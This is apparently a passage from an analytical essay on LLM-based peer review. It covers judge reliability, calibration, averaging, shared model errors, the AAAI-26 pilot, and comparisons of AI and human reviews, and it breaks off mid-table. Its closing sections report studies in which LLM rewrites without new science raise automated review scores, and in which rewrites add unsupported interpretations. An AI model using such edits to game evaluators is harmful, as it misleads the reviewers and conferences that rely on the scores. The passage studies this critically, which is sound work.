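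Results for individual reviews are less stable than the ranking of systems. A review's recall of critical flaws under the original prompts correlated at 0.70 with its recall under the paraphrased prompts and at 0.76 with that under the definitions alone. Repeating the original prompts gave a correlation of 0.68, even though the judge ran at temperature 0, which should make its answers nearly repeatable. Experts found that the judge had missed at least one important flaw argument in 25% of the reviews they audited.

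Reviewer2 found more critical flaws and more minor flaws than any of the other four systems, whether the judge model was Gemini, Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

This result supports the rankings, but the judge's prompt may still matter. Both variants used the same definition of what the judge had to find, whereas the ARR study and PRAIB define a match differently. The robustness test therefore can't rule out that the matching rule caused the gap between 0.5 and 0.93.

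### When no human made the point

If an LLM finds a real error that every human missed, its recall against human reviews doesn't improve, and the error counts as a false positive when precision is calculated. Phan and colleagues avoid this by pooling the flaws from all human and LLM reviews of a paper and having the judge check each one against the manuscript. Recall is then the share of the confirmed flaws that a review contains. For critical flaws, recall was 0.311 for human reviews and 0.644 for Reviewer2. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with a single simple prompt, reached 0.685 on a subset of 60 papers.

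Pooling still favours reviewers who list many points, because every confirmed flaw they raise joins the pool. For one ICLR paper, Reviewer2 contributed 14 of the 28 confirmed flaws and four humans contributed the other 14, so Reviewer2 has a recall of 0.5, as do the four humans combined. If the humans didn't repeat each other, their individual recall averages about 0.13. A conference that replaced a whole panel with Reviewer2 would therefore gain much less than the comparison with a single human suggests.

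Another case shows that recall against human reviews can be a poor measure of an LLM's usefulness. On an ICML paper about training models that work across different kinds of data, three humans together raised 11 confirmed flaws and Reviewer2 also raised 11, but only two were the same. Reviewer2's recall against the humans alone would be 18%. Yet it noticed, for example, that a derivation assumes that gradients are independent when they are often correlated in practice. The humans noticed that the paper never directly measures a property it claims for its method. Reviewer2 also complained that the paper doesn't adequately explain how much computation is needed, although the paper reports training times.

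The manuscript is the best evidence against a complaint like that last one. In the full study, the judge rejected about 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 reported and 16.2% of those from another system, CycleReviewer. Phan and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds because the judge tends not to reject flaws, especially generic ones. A generic flaw such as "The method should be tested on more datasets" is true of almost every paper, so checking the manuscript won't refute it.

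The comparison with experts also may not show that the judge can tell valid flaws from invalid ones. The judge agreed with the experts on the validity of 76.8% of flaws and had an F1 score of 0.875. (F1 is high if the judge accepts most of the flaws that the experts accept and few others.) If the experts considered 77% of the flaws valid, a judge that accepted every flaw would get 77% agreement and an F1 of 0.87.

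Whether several humans raised a point is weak evidence of whether it is valid. The judge confirmed 94.2% of the flaws that only one human raised and 96.4% of those that several raised, but a judge that accepts nearly everything would show little difference anyway. Stronger evidence comes from the experts, who identified 53 flaws raised by single reviewers as both valid and critical, so a criticism that only one reviewer raised can be serious. Criticisms that only an LLM raised deserve the same check by someone who knows the field, particularly for severity, because the judge and the experts had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.347 when rating flaws as critical or minor.

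## Calibration, averaging and testing on new papers

Calibration can correct LLM scores that are too high or too low overall, and averaging several scores of the same paper can improve the ranking. Neither removes errors that a model makes consistently and shares with other models. The finished configuration also needs a test on new papers, because the results on the papers used to choose the best of many configurations usually overstate how good it is.

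### Calibration

Someone who already has human scores for some papers can use them to correct an LLM's scores. Qin and colleagues do this with a straight line:

A′ = a · A + b

a = s_H / s_A

b = H̄ − a · Ā

The factor a scales the LLM's scores so that they vary as much as the human means, and b then shifts their average to the human average. Because a is positive, the papers stay in the same order and ρ doesn't change.

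Suppose five papers have human means of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and an LLM gives them 7, 6, 7, 8 and 7. The LLM's scores have an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with 5 and 1.41 for the human means, so a is 2.24 and b is −10.65. The table compares this correction with two simpler ones.

| Correction | Scores | Bias | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 6, 7, 8, 7 | +2 | 2.0 | 2.37 |
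| Match average and spread | 5, 2.8, 5, 7.2, 5 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.49 |
| Subtract 2 | 5, 4, 5, 6, 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.26 |
| Replace every score with 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.41 |

Matching the average and spread removes the bias, but the errors are still larger than those of a constant score, because stretching the LLM's scores also stretches the part unrelated to the human scores. The slope that minimizes RMSE, r · s_H / s_A, is smaller. In this example r is 0.447 and that slope is exactly 1, so subtracting two points works best.

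The same thing would happen with real scores. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with the standard prompt, subtracting the average bias would give an RMSE of about 1.13. Also matching the spread would raise it to about 1.29. Qin and colleagues match the spread for a different reason, to put four models on one scale before comparing research areas.

Correcting the average takes few papers. DeepSeek's errors have a standard deviation of about 1.13 points, so 100 papers with human scores would give an estimate of its bias with a standard error of 0.11. But the correction applies only to the configuration it was fitted to. In the study by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, a correction fitted to GPT-5.4 would have left Gemini's scores far too high, because Gemini's medians were two points higher than GPT-5.4's. They also found that the LLMs used a narrower part of the scale than human reviewers did, so the factor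 a would usually be above 1. If a model gives nearly every paper the same score, a becomes very large, and the correction turns a chance difference of one point into several points.

### What remains after calibration

Fitting a single calibration line to all papers can leave large errors in particular research areas. After Qin and colleagues calibrated the scores, the average gap between model and human scores was at most 0.11 points for papers on generative models and reinforcement learning. But all four models scored papers on learning theory too low, by 0.36 to 0.62 points. They scored papers on societal and ethical questions too high and ranked those papers less well.

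Within each area, the four models mostly erred in the same direction. Across the 28 combinations of area and model, the area accounts for 87% of the variation in average bias that remains after calibration, although Qin and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Averaging the four models' scores would therefore leave most of these errors in place.

Part of the gap for learning theory could arise even if the model isn't biased against theory. If human reviewers rate an area d points above the overall average, a calibrated model whose scores have a correlation of r with theirs will typically rate it only r · d above. With r at 0.42, human scores for learning-theory papers would have to be 0.6 to 1.1 points above average for this effect to explain the whole gap, which seems like a lot.

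Another possible cause is the conversion of PDFs to text, which can damage formulas. Learning-theory papers have about 27 formulas in their main text, compared with 11 for papers on societal and ethical questions. But the models ranked learning-theory papers relatively well, which would be surprising if they couldn't read the mathematics.

The ranking is weaker for societal and ethical papers partly because their human scores are less reliable than those in the other areas.

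A conference could fit a separate correction for each area. For learning theory, which has 200 papers in this sample, the standard error would be about 0.08 points. Unlike a single line fitted to all papers, separate corrections would change the order of papers from different areas. They would also reproduce any favouritism among the human reviewers, because a gap between model and human scores could mean either that the models underrate theory or that people overrate it.

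### Long titles and many formulas

Qin and colleagues also looked for features of papers that go with a larger gap between LLM and human scores. The gap was 0.74 to 0.91 points higher for the third of papers with the longest titles than for the third with the shortest, after adjusting for research area, the authors' characteristics, and the human score that SciBERT predicted from the text. It was 0.10 to 0.29 points lower for the papers with the most formulas per page of text than for those with the fewest. Both results hold for all four models.

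The gap is the LLM's score minus the human score, so it could be larger for papers with long titles because LLMs score them higher or because humans score them lower. The association was strongest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose scores hardly varied. If a model gave every paper the same score, any association between titles and the gap would come from the human scores alone. Much of the 0.91 for Claude therefore probably reflects lower human scores for papers with long titles. The adjustment for SciBERT's prediction should have removed some of this, but SciBERT explains only 37% of the variance in human scores.

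The comparison also doesn't adjust for a paper's other features, such as its length or the size of its appendix. In a simpler regression that includes all the features at once, there is still a gap of 0.009 to 0.014 points per character of title. But neither analysis can show what effect changing a paper's title would have.

*TitleTrap* (Du, 2025) tested in a controlled experiment whether a title's style affects LLM review scores. Du gave each abstract three titles: a branded name followed by a colon, a plain description, and a question. A language model had written the abstracts, on common topics in computer vision and language technology, and GPT-4o and Claude reviewed every pair under the same instructions. Changing the title's style alone could change the scores. However, the experiment varied style instead of length and used abstracts instead of papers, so it doesn't confirm the association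 that Qin and colleagues found.

### Why an average can rank papers that single scores can't

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* illustrates the benefit of averaging with four invented articles, each scored five times.

| Article | Human score | Five LLM scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
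| C | 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 |
| D | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

The most common score is a 3 for every article. If these frequencies are the true probabilities, a single run would give all four articles a 3 about 38% of the time, in which case it wouldn't rank them. The averages put them in the right order, because the model's occasional other scores show whether it tends to rate an article higher or lower. But averaging doesn't bring the scores closer to the human ones. The MAE is 0.8 points both for the averages and, on average, for a single run.

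How much averaging improves a correlation depends on how similar the scores are. Let r₁ be the correlation of a single LLM score with the human score, and q the correlation between two LLM scores of the same paper. The average of n scores then has a correlation of

rₙ = r₁ · √( n / [1 + (n − 1) · q] )

which approaches r₁ / √q as n grows. If r₁ is 0.30 and q is 0.9, no number of runs can raise the correlation above 0.32. With a q of 0.5, the limit is 0.42. Averaging therefore helps most when single scores are erratic.

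Varying the wording makes the scores less similar. For Gemma3, averaging ten scores from several equivalent wordings ranked articles better than averaging ten from one wording in 15 of the 16 groups of wordings, and the exception had many missing scores. The gain was small, about 0.03 on average, but in 11 of the 15 groups the mixture also beat the best single wording. This is useful because someone without human scores can't tell which wording is best.

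The gains for the other five models were much larger. For each of them, the average over all 58 prompts had a higher correlation than the best single prompt. The correlation rose from 0.326 with the best prompt to 0.433 with the average for Qwen3, and from 0.257 to 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1. But these models answered each prompt only once, so the gains combine the effect of varying the wording with the effect of averaging 58 scores instead of using one.

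For GPT-4.1-mini, we can partly separate the effect of averaging over repeated runs from the effect of varying the wording. The model can output a probability for each score, and weighting the scores by these probabilities approximates an average over many runs of one prompt. This raised the average correlation from 0.400 to 0.486. Averaging over all 58 prompts gave 0.523, so about 70% of the gain was available from a single wording.

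Messing found that averaging also helps LLM judges predict human preferences. On 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, a single judge that rated each answer from 1 to 5 agreed with the human voter 67.0% of the time. Averaging over three judges and five prompts raised agreement to 72.5%. When the judges compared the two answers directly, averaging raised it by only 1.3 points.

Averaging over more prompts, judges and runs soon stops being worth the cost. In Messing's safety ratings, using three prompts with each of three judges reduced the standard error by 49% compared with a single prompt and judge, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs of each combination cost 120 times as much as the single prompt and judge, but reduced the error by only another 5%.

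### Shared errors

Averaging over several models seems safer than relying on one, but it works only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine LLMs from seven model families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

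k / [1 + (k − 1) · φ]

independent judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth no more than 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. This comparison slightly favors the best judge, because one learns which judge is best only by checking the answers. The task is far simpler than reviewing a paper, so the figure of two votes may not apply to peer review.

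There is some direct evidence for paper reviews. In the 60-paper sample of Baumann and colleagues, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49, and they cite earlier work that found an average of 0.48 between LLM reviewers. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since two good reviewers should often agree. But GPT-5.1 correlated at only 0.26 with a human reviewer, and Claude at 0.12. If the models shared only what human reviewers also have in common, they would correlate with each other at about

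0.26 · 0.12 / 0.14 ≈ 0.22

The rest must come from something the models share with each other but not with people. It could be a prejudice, or a real quality of papers that human reviewers overlook. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for 0.49 runs from 0.27 to 0.66, so the excess is probably real.

By the formula for averages, averaging the scores of any number of such models would raise the correlation with a single human reviewer from 0.15 to at most 0.21. The average of four human reviewers would correlate with a fifth at about 0.23. However, Baumann and colleagues gave both models the same prompt, and different prompts might have made their scores less alike.

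*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) supports this last point. It tests which planted errors different AI reviewers notice in astrophysics papers. The correlation between two reviewers' detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, depending on the pair. It was 0.48 between a single LLM request and a tool-using agent with the same prompt, even though the two work very differently.

These correlations affect how much a second reviewer adds. If two reviewers each notice a share p of the errors and their detections correlate at c, the chance that both miss an error is

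(1 − p)² + c · p · (1 − p)

For example, if each notices 30% of the errors, together they notice 47% when c is 0.2 but only 40% when it is 0.54.

AI reviewers also tend to repeat each other's criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Criticisms overlapped in 21.0% of pairs when the reviewers were two different AIs and in 3.1% when they were two humans.

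The difference between 21% and 3% is partly due to the length of the reviews. The figures seem to be the percentage of pairs of individual criticisms that match. A human review contained 8.8 criticisms on average, so at 3.1% each criticism would have about 0.27 matches in another human's review. This fits the study's finding that one human reviewer covers 25.8% of another's points. The AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, which gives about 0.9 matches each. By this rough measure, AI reviewers repeat each other about three times as much as humans do, compared with seven times if we use the percentages alone.

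Combining LLM reviewers can still help. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), combinations of reviewer personas consistently predicted ICLR decisions better than single personas did, and the combination of all of them did best. This may be because some personas, such as the permissive and the critical one, disagreed strongly with the others.

### Why the best configuration looks too good

Researchers who try many configurations and report the best one partly select for luck. If K configurations are equally good and their errors are independent, Messing gives the expected inflation as

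E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] · σ

where the Z's are random draws from a standard bell curve and σ is the standard error of one configuration's result. The first factor is 1.16 for five configurations and 2.04 for thirty. The table shows what this does when every configuration has a true correlation of 0.30 with human scores.

| Configurations tried | Best correlation, 100 papers | Best correlation, 1,000 papers |
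|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Six models with five prompts each make thirty configurations. If every configuration had a true correlation of 0.30 with human reviews, the best would appear to reach 0.48 on 100 papers and would fall back to 0.30 on new ones. But configurations tested on the same papers share some of their errors, and if half of the error variance is shared, the best would reach only about 0.43.

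Choosing the best configuration is sensible because some really are better than others, but it is a mistake to report its result on the papers used to choose it. This hardly matters when there are many papers and few configurations. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their standard prompt on the same 7,083 papers they used to choose it from ten, but luck could have added no more than about 0.02 to its correlation.

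Averaging also reduces the inflation, because it makes σ smaller. Messing cites a report that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published only the best result. Picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add an expected 56 points to the rating with one LLM judge and one prompt, but only 32 with three judges and five prompts.

### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

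Researchers should choose the configuration on one set of papers and report its agreement with human reviews on another. Anything fitted to human scores, including the prompt, any reference papers in it and the calibration, should be fitted on the first set. Messing recommends starting with a small pilot that crosses several prompts with several models, to find out whether the prompt or the model causes most of the variation.

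If there are too few papers for two large sets, cross-validation is an alternative. *Style over Substance?* divided the papers into five parts and predicted the acceptance decisions in each part with a curve fitted to the other four. This avoids inflated results from fitting the curve, but a prompt chosen by looking at all five parts would still seem better than it is.

A random split also can't show whether the configuration will work next year, because both halves come from the same conference, with the same rating scale, reviewer instructions and popular topics. A test set from a later year or another venue is harder and more informative. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez warn that their results, from one conference year, may not hold elsewhere. Later papers are also less likely to appear in a model's training data, although LLMs may have written more of their supposedly human reviews.

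Measuring how well a model ranks papers requires a larger test set than measuring its bias. If the model's errors vary as much as DeepSeek's, about 500 papers are enough to estimate the bias to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence. Estimating a correlation of 0.30 to within 0.05 takes about 1,300 papers.

A study should report the agreement of every prompt it tried, including the ones it abandoned. Readers can then see how much the agreement depends on the wording and judge how much of the best result may be due to luck. For Llama 4 Scout, the correlations for the 58 prompts ranged from 0.027 to 0.403, and reporting only the best prompt would have hidden this spread.

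Reports should give the exact, dated name of the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the method of extracting the paper's text, because other researchers need these details to repeat an experiment with confidence. The abstract of the 58-prompt study, for example, refers to "ChatGPT 4o-mini", but its methods section names a different model, gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14.

Each new model needs to be tested, even if the prompt stays the same. A test on a few hundred papers with human scores would reveal a change in leniency, which a new calibration could correct. But it might miss a moderate loss of ranking ability. With 300 papers, the 95% margin of error for a correlation of 0.30 is about 0.10, so a fall from 0.35 to 0.30 could easily go unnoticed.

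## What the variation means for using automated review

Switching the model or the prompt does a lot of harm when an LLM's score decides whether a paper gets in, but little when the LLM gives authors optional advice, because they can ignore bad comments.

### Four uses

| Use | What the LLM has to get right | Harm from a change of model or prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback to authors | Individual criticisms that are correct and worth acting on | Small: an author misses a problem or wastes time on a false one |
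| Extra review for human decision-makers | The same, plus a sense of which problems are serious | Moderate: a bad criticism can sway the people who decide |
| Sorting submissions | The order of the papers, and also the level of the scores if there is a fixed cutoff | Large: different papers miss out on human reviewers |
| Deciding acceptance | The order of papers near the cutoff, and often the level too | Very large: different papers get in |

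An LLM's scores hardly matter if it only writes comments. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from the 2017 ACL conference, with prompts taken from the conference's reviewer guidelines. Four models accepted nearly every paper. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds, although the conference had accepted less than 25% of submissions. GPT-5 prompted this way is unfit to decide acceptance, but its comments may still be useful. Verma notes that AAAI, a major AI conference, built its review system on GPT-5.

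Using an LLM to sort submissions depends on how well it ranks them. If ICLR had let an LLM reject the lowest-scoring fifth of its 19,525 submissions in 2026 before anyone read them, it would have lost some of the 27% that human reviewers rate highest. If the scores follow a bell curve and correlate with the human ones at 0.42, as with the best of Qin and colleagues' ten prompts, the conference would have lost about 7% of these top papers, or nearly 400. With the worst prompt (0.32), it would have lost about 10%, or 540. Rejecting papers at random would have lost 20%. The LLM is much better than chance, but with the worst prompt some 140 more strong papers would have missed human review than with the best.

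We can estimate the effect on acceptance in the same way. In the 60-paper sample of Baumann and colleagues, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49. If each model accepted its top 27% of papers, it would reject about half of the papers that the other accepted. This is almost exactly how much the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 disagreed. Replacing one LLM with another would therefore change the list of accepted papers about as much as replacing one human committee with another, so arbitrariness alone is a weak argument against automated decisions. (Changing the prompt as well might change more of the list.)

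### The AAAI-26 pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of an extra review, in which AAAI's 2026 conference added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Each AI review was labelled as such for authors and reviewers, contained no score or recommendation, and did not replace any human reviewer.

Every paper went through the same sequence of steps. The LLM examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run Python code to check the evaluations and mathematics, and search the web to compare the paper with earlier work. It then drafted, criticized and revised its review. A further automated check looked for problems such as revealed author identities, and people inspected what it flagged. The system produced all the reviews in less than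 a day, for less than a dollar per paper.

Biswas and colleagues also compared this elaborate set-up with a single prompt. For the test, they had an LLM plant 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy.

| Type of planted error | Caught by a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
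| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system caught 50% more errors. The stages, tools and extra computation may all have contributed, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Adding steps can also lose information. The significance stage caught 53% of significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so it left out at least 13 errors that the system had already caught.

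In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors, reviewers and senior committee members rated individual human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the AI reviews better than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). On the other three criteria, respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues, contain technical errors and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and significance, followed by nitpicking and excessive length.

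Most of these complaints are about how automated reviews judge the seriousness of problems, while the praise is mainly for finding them. Automated review is therefore better suited to giving authors feedback than to making decisions.

The survey has some weaknesses. Authors sent in only 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. Respondents also knew which reviews came from the AI.

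Reviewers and committee members were split on whether the AI review could substitute for a human one. About 47% agreed that it raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper, but several people read each review. If three people each had an independent 13.8% chance of changing their evaluation, the AI review would affect at least one of them on 36% of papers. An AI review can therefore influence decisions even without a score, and a different model or prompt could influence them differently.

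### Is agreement with humans the right test?

If human reviewers miss many problems and often disagree with each other, an LLM could agree poorly with them because it reviews better. Two 2026 studies therefore compared the quality of the reviews instead of their similarity.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually strong human ones. They used 124 drafts submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review papers before authors send them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs,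 overall and in every area of reviewing they examined. King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors compared a sample of pairs without knowing which reviews were the AI's, and also preferred the AI's in the large majority of cases.

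Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. These experts had studied the papers, and they judged whether each criticism was correct and significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. In the table, a criticism counts as "fully useful" if it got the top rating on all three. The last column is calculated from the study's totals.

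| Reviewer | Correct | Fully useful | Fully useful criticisms per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% | 2.2 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest share of fully useful criticisms, the study's headline result, but the best human reviewer gave the author about twice as many. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms, and the humans had no such limit. The limit seems more likely to have raised the AI's share than lowered it, because a reviewer who can name only five problems will leave out the trivial ones, though Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for the AI. An author who wants to hear about every serious problem would be better off with the best human reviewer, but nobody knows in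 advance who that will be.

Agreement figures also leave out valid criticisms that only the AI reviewers made. In the study, about 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the experts considered 82% of those correct. For example, one AI reviewer opened a paper's source code and noticed that it was unclear which version of a formula the researchers had used. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't usually check code because it takes too long.

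### Three replies

An AI judge may favour AI-written text, so King and Worthington used a judge from a different company's model family, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style as a test, and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. But models from different companies often share errors, so using a different family offers limited protection.

Kim and colleagues' data suggest that an AI judge can greatly overrate AI reviews. In their benchmark, an AI judge applies the experts' three criteria. It rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as fully useful, while the experts rated 60% that way. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 75% and 53%, and for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 53% and 50%. The benchmark uses 78 papers instead of 82, which can't explain gaps this large. The judge also overrated some models' reviews more than others. The experts put GPT-5.2 ten points ahead of Gemini, and the AI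 judge put it 36 points ahead. These figures don't include human reviews, so they don't show that the judge prefers AI text to human text.

The former editors' preference is harder to dismiss, since they are human. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that the editors can't have judged the reviews' scientific depth without reading the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would. In an example from Kim and colleagues, Claude criticized a paper on air quality for not correcting a known bias in its pollution data. The criticism sounds expert and the bias is real, but the paper corrects it with an equation and several lines of text. Someone who had only skimmed the paper might well have been impressed by the criticism. King and Worthington's check against the manuscripts should catch mistakes like this, but not true criticisms that are irrelevant.

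The experts complained most often that the AI reviewers didn't know what is normal in a field, a point made in 54 of 260 critical comments. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for omitting details needed to reproduce its analysis. An expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps such material internal and doesn't expect authors to share it.

In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that King and Worthington have shown, to a limited extent, that AI reviews can help improve papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. The study's design supports this distinction, because RapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper is good enough for a particular journal. The comparison therefore hardly tests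 the judgment that an editor needs most. King and Worthington also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

Even when it is only advisory, a thorough AI review creates extra work if authors must answer every point, as most journals require. Li once saw an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper, and argues that no study has tested how AI reviews affect a normal journal review cycle. AAAI's authors did not have to answer the AI point by point, which may have led them to judge its reviews more favorably.

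### Would another prompt or model give the same result?

King and Worthington used two very different prompts and report that the AI reviews did better than the human ones on every criterion they measured. The margin was wide enough that a small change in the prompt's wording is unlikely to reverse the result. A different model might, because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all the AI reviews. King and Worthington cite two other comparisons with conflicting results. On 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. On 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by three AI models above the human ones on five of seven criteria. These studies differ in models, journals and judges, so we can't tell what caused the difference in results.

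Kim and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers beat the best human reviewer is more fragile, because it holds for only one of three models. GPT-5.2's share of fully useful criticisms was 11.6 percentage points above the best human's (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 20.3). With the same prompt and papers, Claude's share was 8.0 points lower than GPT-5.2's and Gemini's was 10.4 points lower, so neither was clearly ahead of the best human.

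The limit on the number of criticisms matters at least as much. In the benchmark, GPT-5.4 could raise at most five and covered 27% of the human criticisms that experts had rated fully useful. With a limit of 15, it covered 42%, and the AI judge still rated about 95% of its criticisms as fully useful. This moved its F1 score, which combines the two percentages, from tenth among twelve models to above all the others. The comparison isn't fair because the other models still had a limit of five, but it shows that changing one number in a prompt can easily change which model looks best.

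This instability is tolerable when the reviews serve as feedback to authors. An author who isn't satisfied with one model's comments can ask another, and the two lists together will probably cover more than either alone. The instability matters more when a conference adds a single official review to each paper, because its choice of model and limit determines what thousands of authors and area chairs read.

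### The case against automation

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews at all, because these systems fail two conditions that any automated system would have to meet. It must preserve the variety of opinion among reviewers, and it must not let authors raise their scores without improving the science.

Baumann and colleagues measured variety by comparing the embeddings of reviews. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.470 when written by humans, 0.553 when written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.646 when written by GPT-5.1. Some of this similarity comes from stock phrases. Claude's most common phrase, "how does the method handle", appeared in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while no human phrase reached 1%. For reviews of the same paper, the gap in similarity between AI and human reviews grew when they compared only the weaknesses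 and questions, so the similarity among AI reviews isn't limited to summaries and praise.

The effect is much weaker in real reviews. Among reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, those flagged as fully AI-generated had a similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. This may be because real reviewers use many models and prompts, whereas the controlled test used a single prompt. If so, some of the lost variety comes from using a single configuration, and a conference could restore part of it by mixing several.

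Their most important argument is that human reviewers' errors partly cancel when an area chair weighs several reviews, because the reviewers are biased and inconsistent in different ways. One model repeats its errors from paper to paper, like the low scores for learning theory that Qin and colleagues found even after calibration. A theorist who draws a hostile human reviewer may get a friendlier one next time, but resubmitting wouldn't help if every conference used a model with the same bias. This is the main difference between an LLM and the NeurIPS committees, and it remains even if the LLM is right more often on average.

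Baumann and colleagues argue that the prospect of better models is no reason to use a system that fails now, and that meeting the two conditions still wouldn't settle who is accountable for a wrong decision. Their argument is stronger against automated decisions than against optional feedback, where there is no decision to account for and nothing to gain from a higher score.

### Cosmetic edits

Baumann and colleagues also had an LLM rewrite 60 papers in response to an AI review, without new experiments. The rewritten versions scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of prompts and models. Most of the changes were stylistic. The more substantive ones mostly added interpretations that the results didn't support.

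Hatzel and colleagues limited the edits more strictly and used all 984 of their ARR papers. In their main test, Qwen3.6-35B reviewed and edited each paper over ten rounds, with a prompt that allowed only superficial changes. As a baseline, the model also reviewed the unedited papers ten times.

| Papers | Score went up | Unchanged | Score went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
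| All, cosmetic edits | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Rejected, no edits | 26% | 45% | 29% |
| Rejected, cosmetic edits | 42% | 39% | 19% |

The abstract reports only that scores rose for 36% of papers after the edits, which makes the edits look more effective than they are. Running the review again without edits raised the scores of 27% of papers. The edits increased that share by nine percentage points and reduced the share of falling scores by six. The effect is real but small by the usual statistical standard (0.20 standard deviations). For a single author, random variation between runs affects the score more than the editing does.

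The effect was larger for rejected papers (0.32 standard deviations). It could do the most damage there, because if a conference used a cutoff, many of the papers just below it would be like these.

Results also depended on the type of editing. A looser prompt, modelled on the one Baumann and colleagues used, produced no clear gain. Allowing fabricated results didn't help much either, perhaps because the model mostly avoided fabrication or because the changes made the papers inconsistent. Hatzel and colleagues also used the same model and review prompt for the author's side and the conference's side. A real author wouldn't usually know the conference's configuration, and the study didn't test whether the gains carry over to a different one. Gains did carry over in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, where papers that OpenAI's models had rewritten also scored higher with Claude, though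 usually by less than with OpenAI's own models.

A higher score after such edits may not be a mistake, since clearer writing makes a paper better. Human reviewers might have raised their scores too, but they never saw the edited versions.

### Confident and cautious writing

*Style over Substance?* provides a cleaner test because it compares two versions of the same paper that differ mainly in how confidently they are written. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR papers, with instructions not to change the scientific content, and six models reviewed both versions. The last two columns show how often only one version scored above the acceptance threshold.

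| Model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
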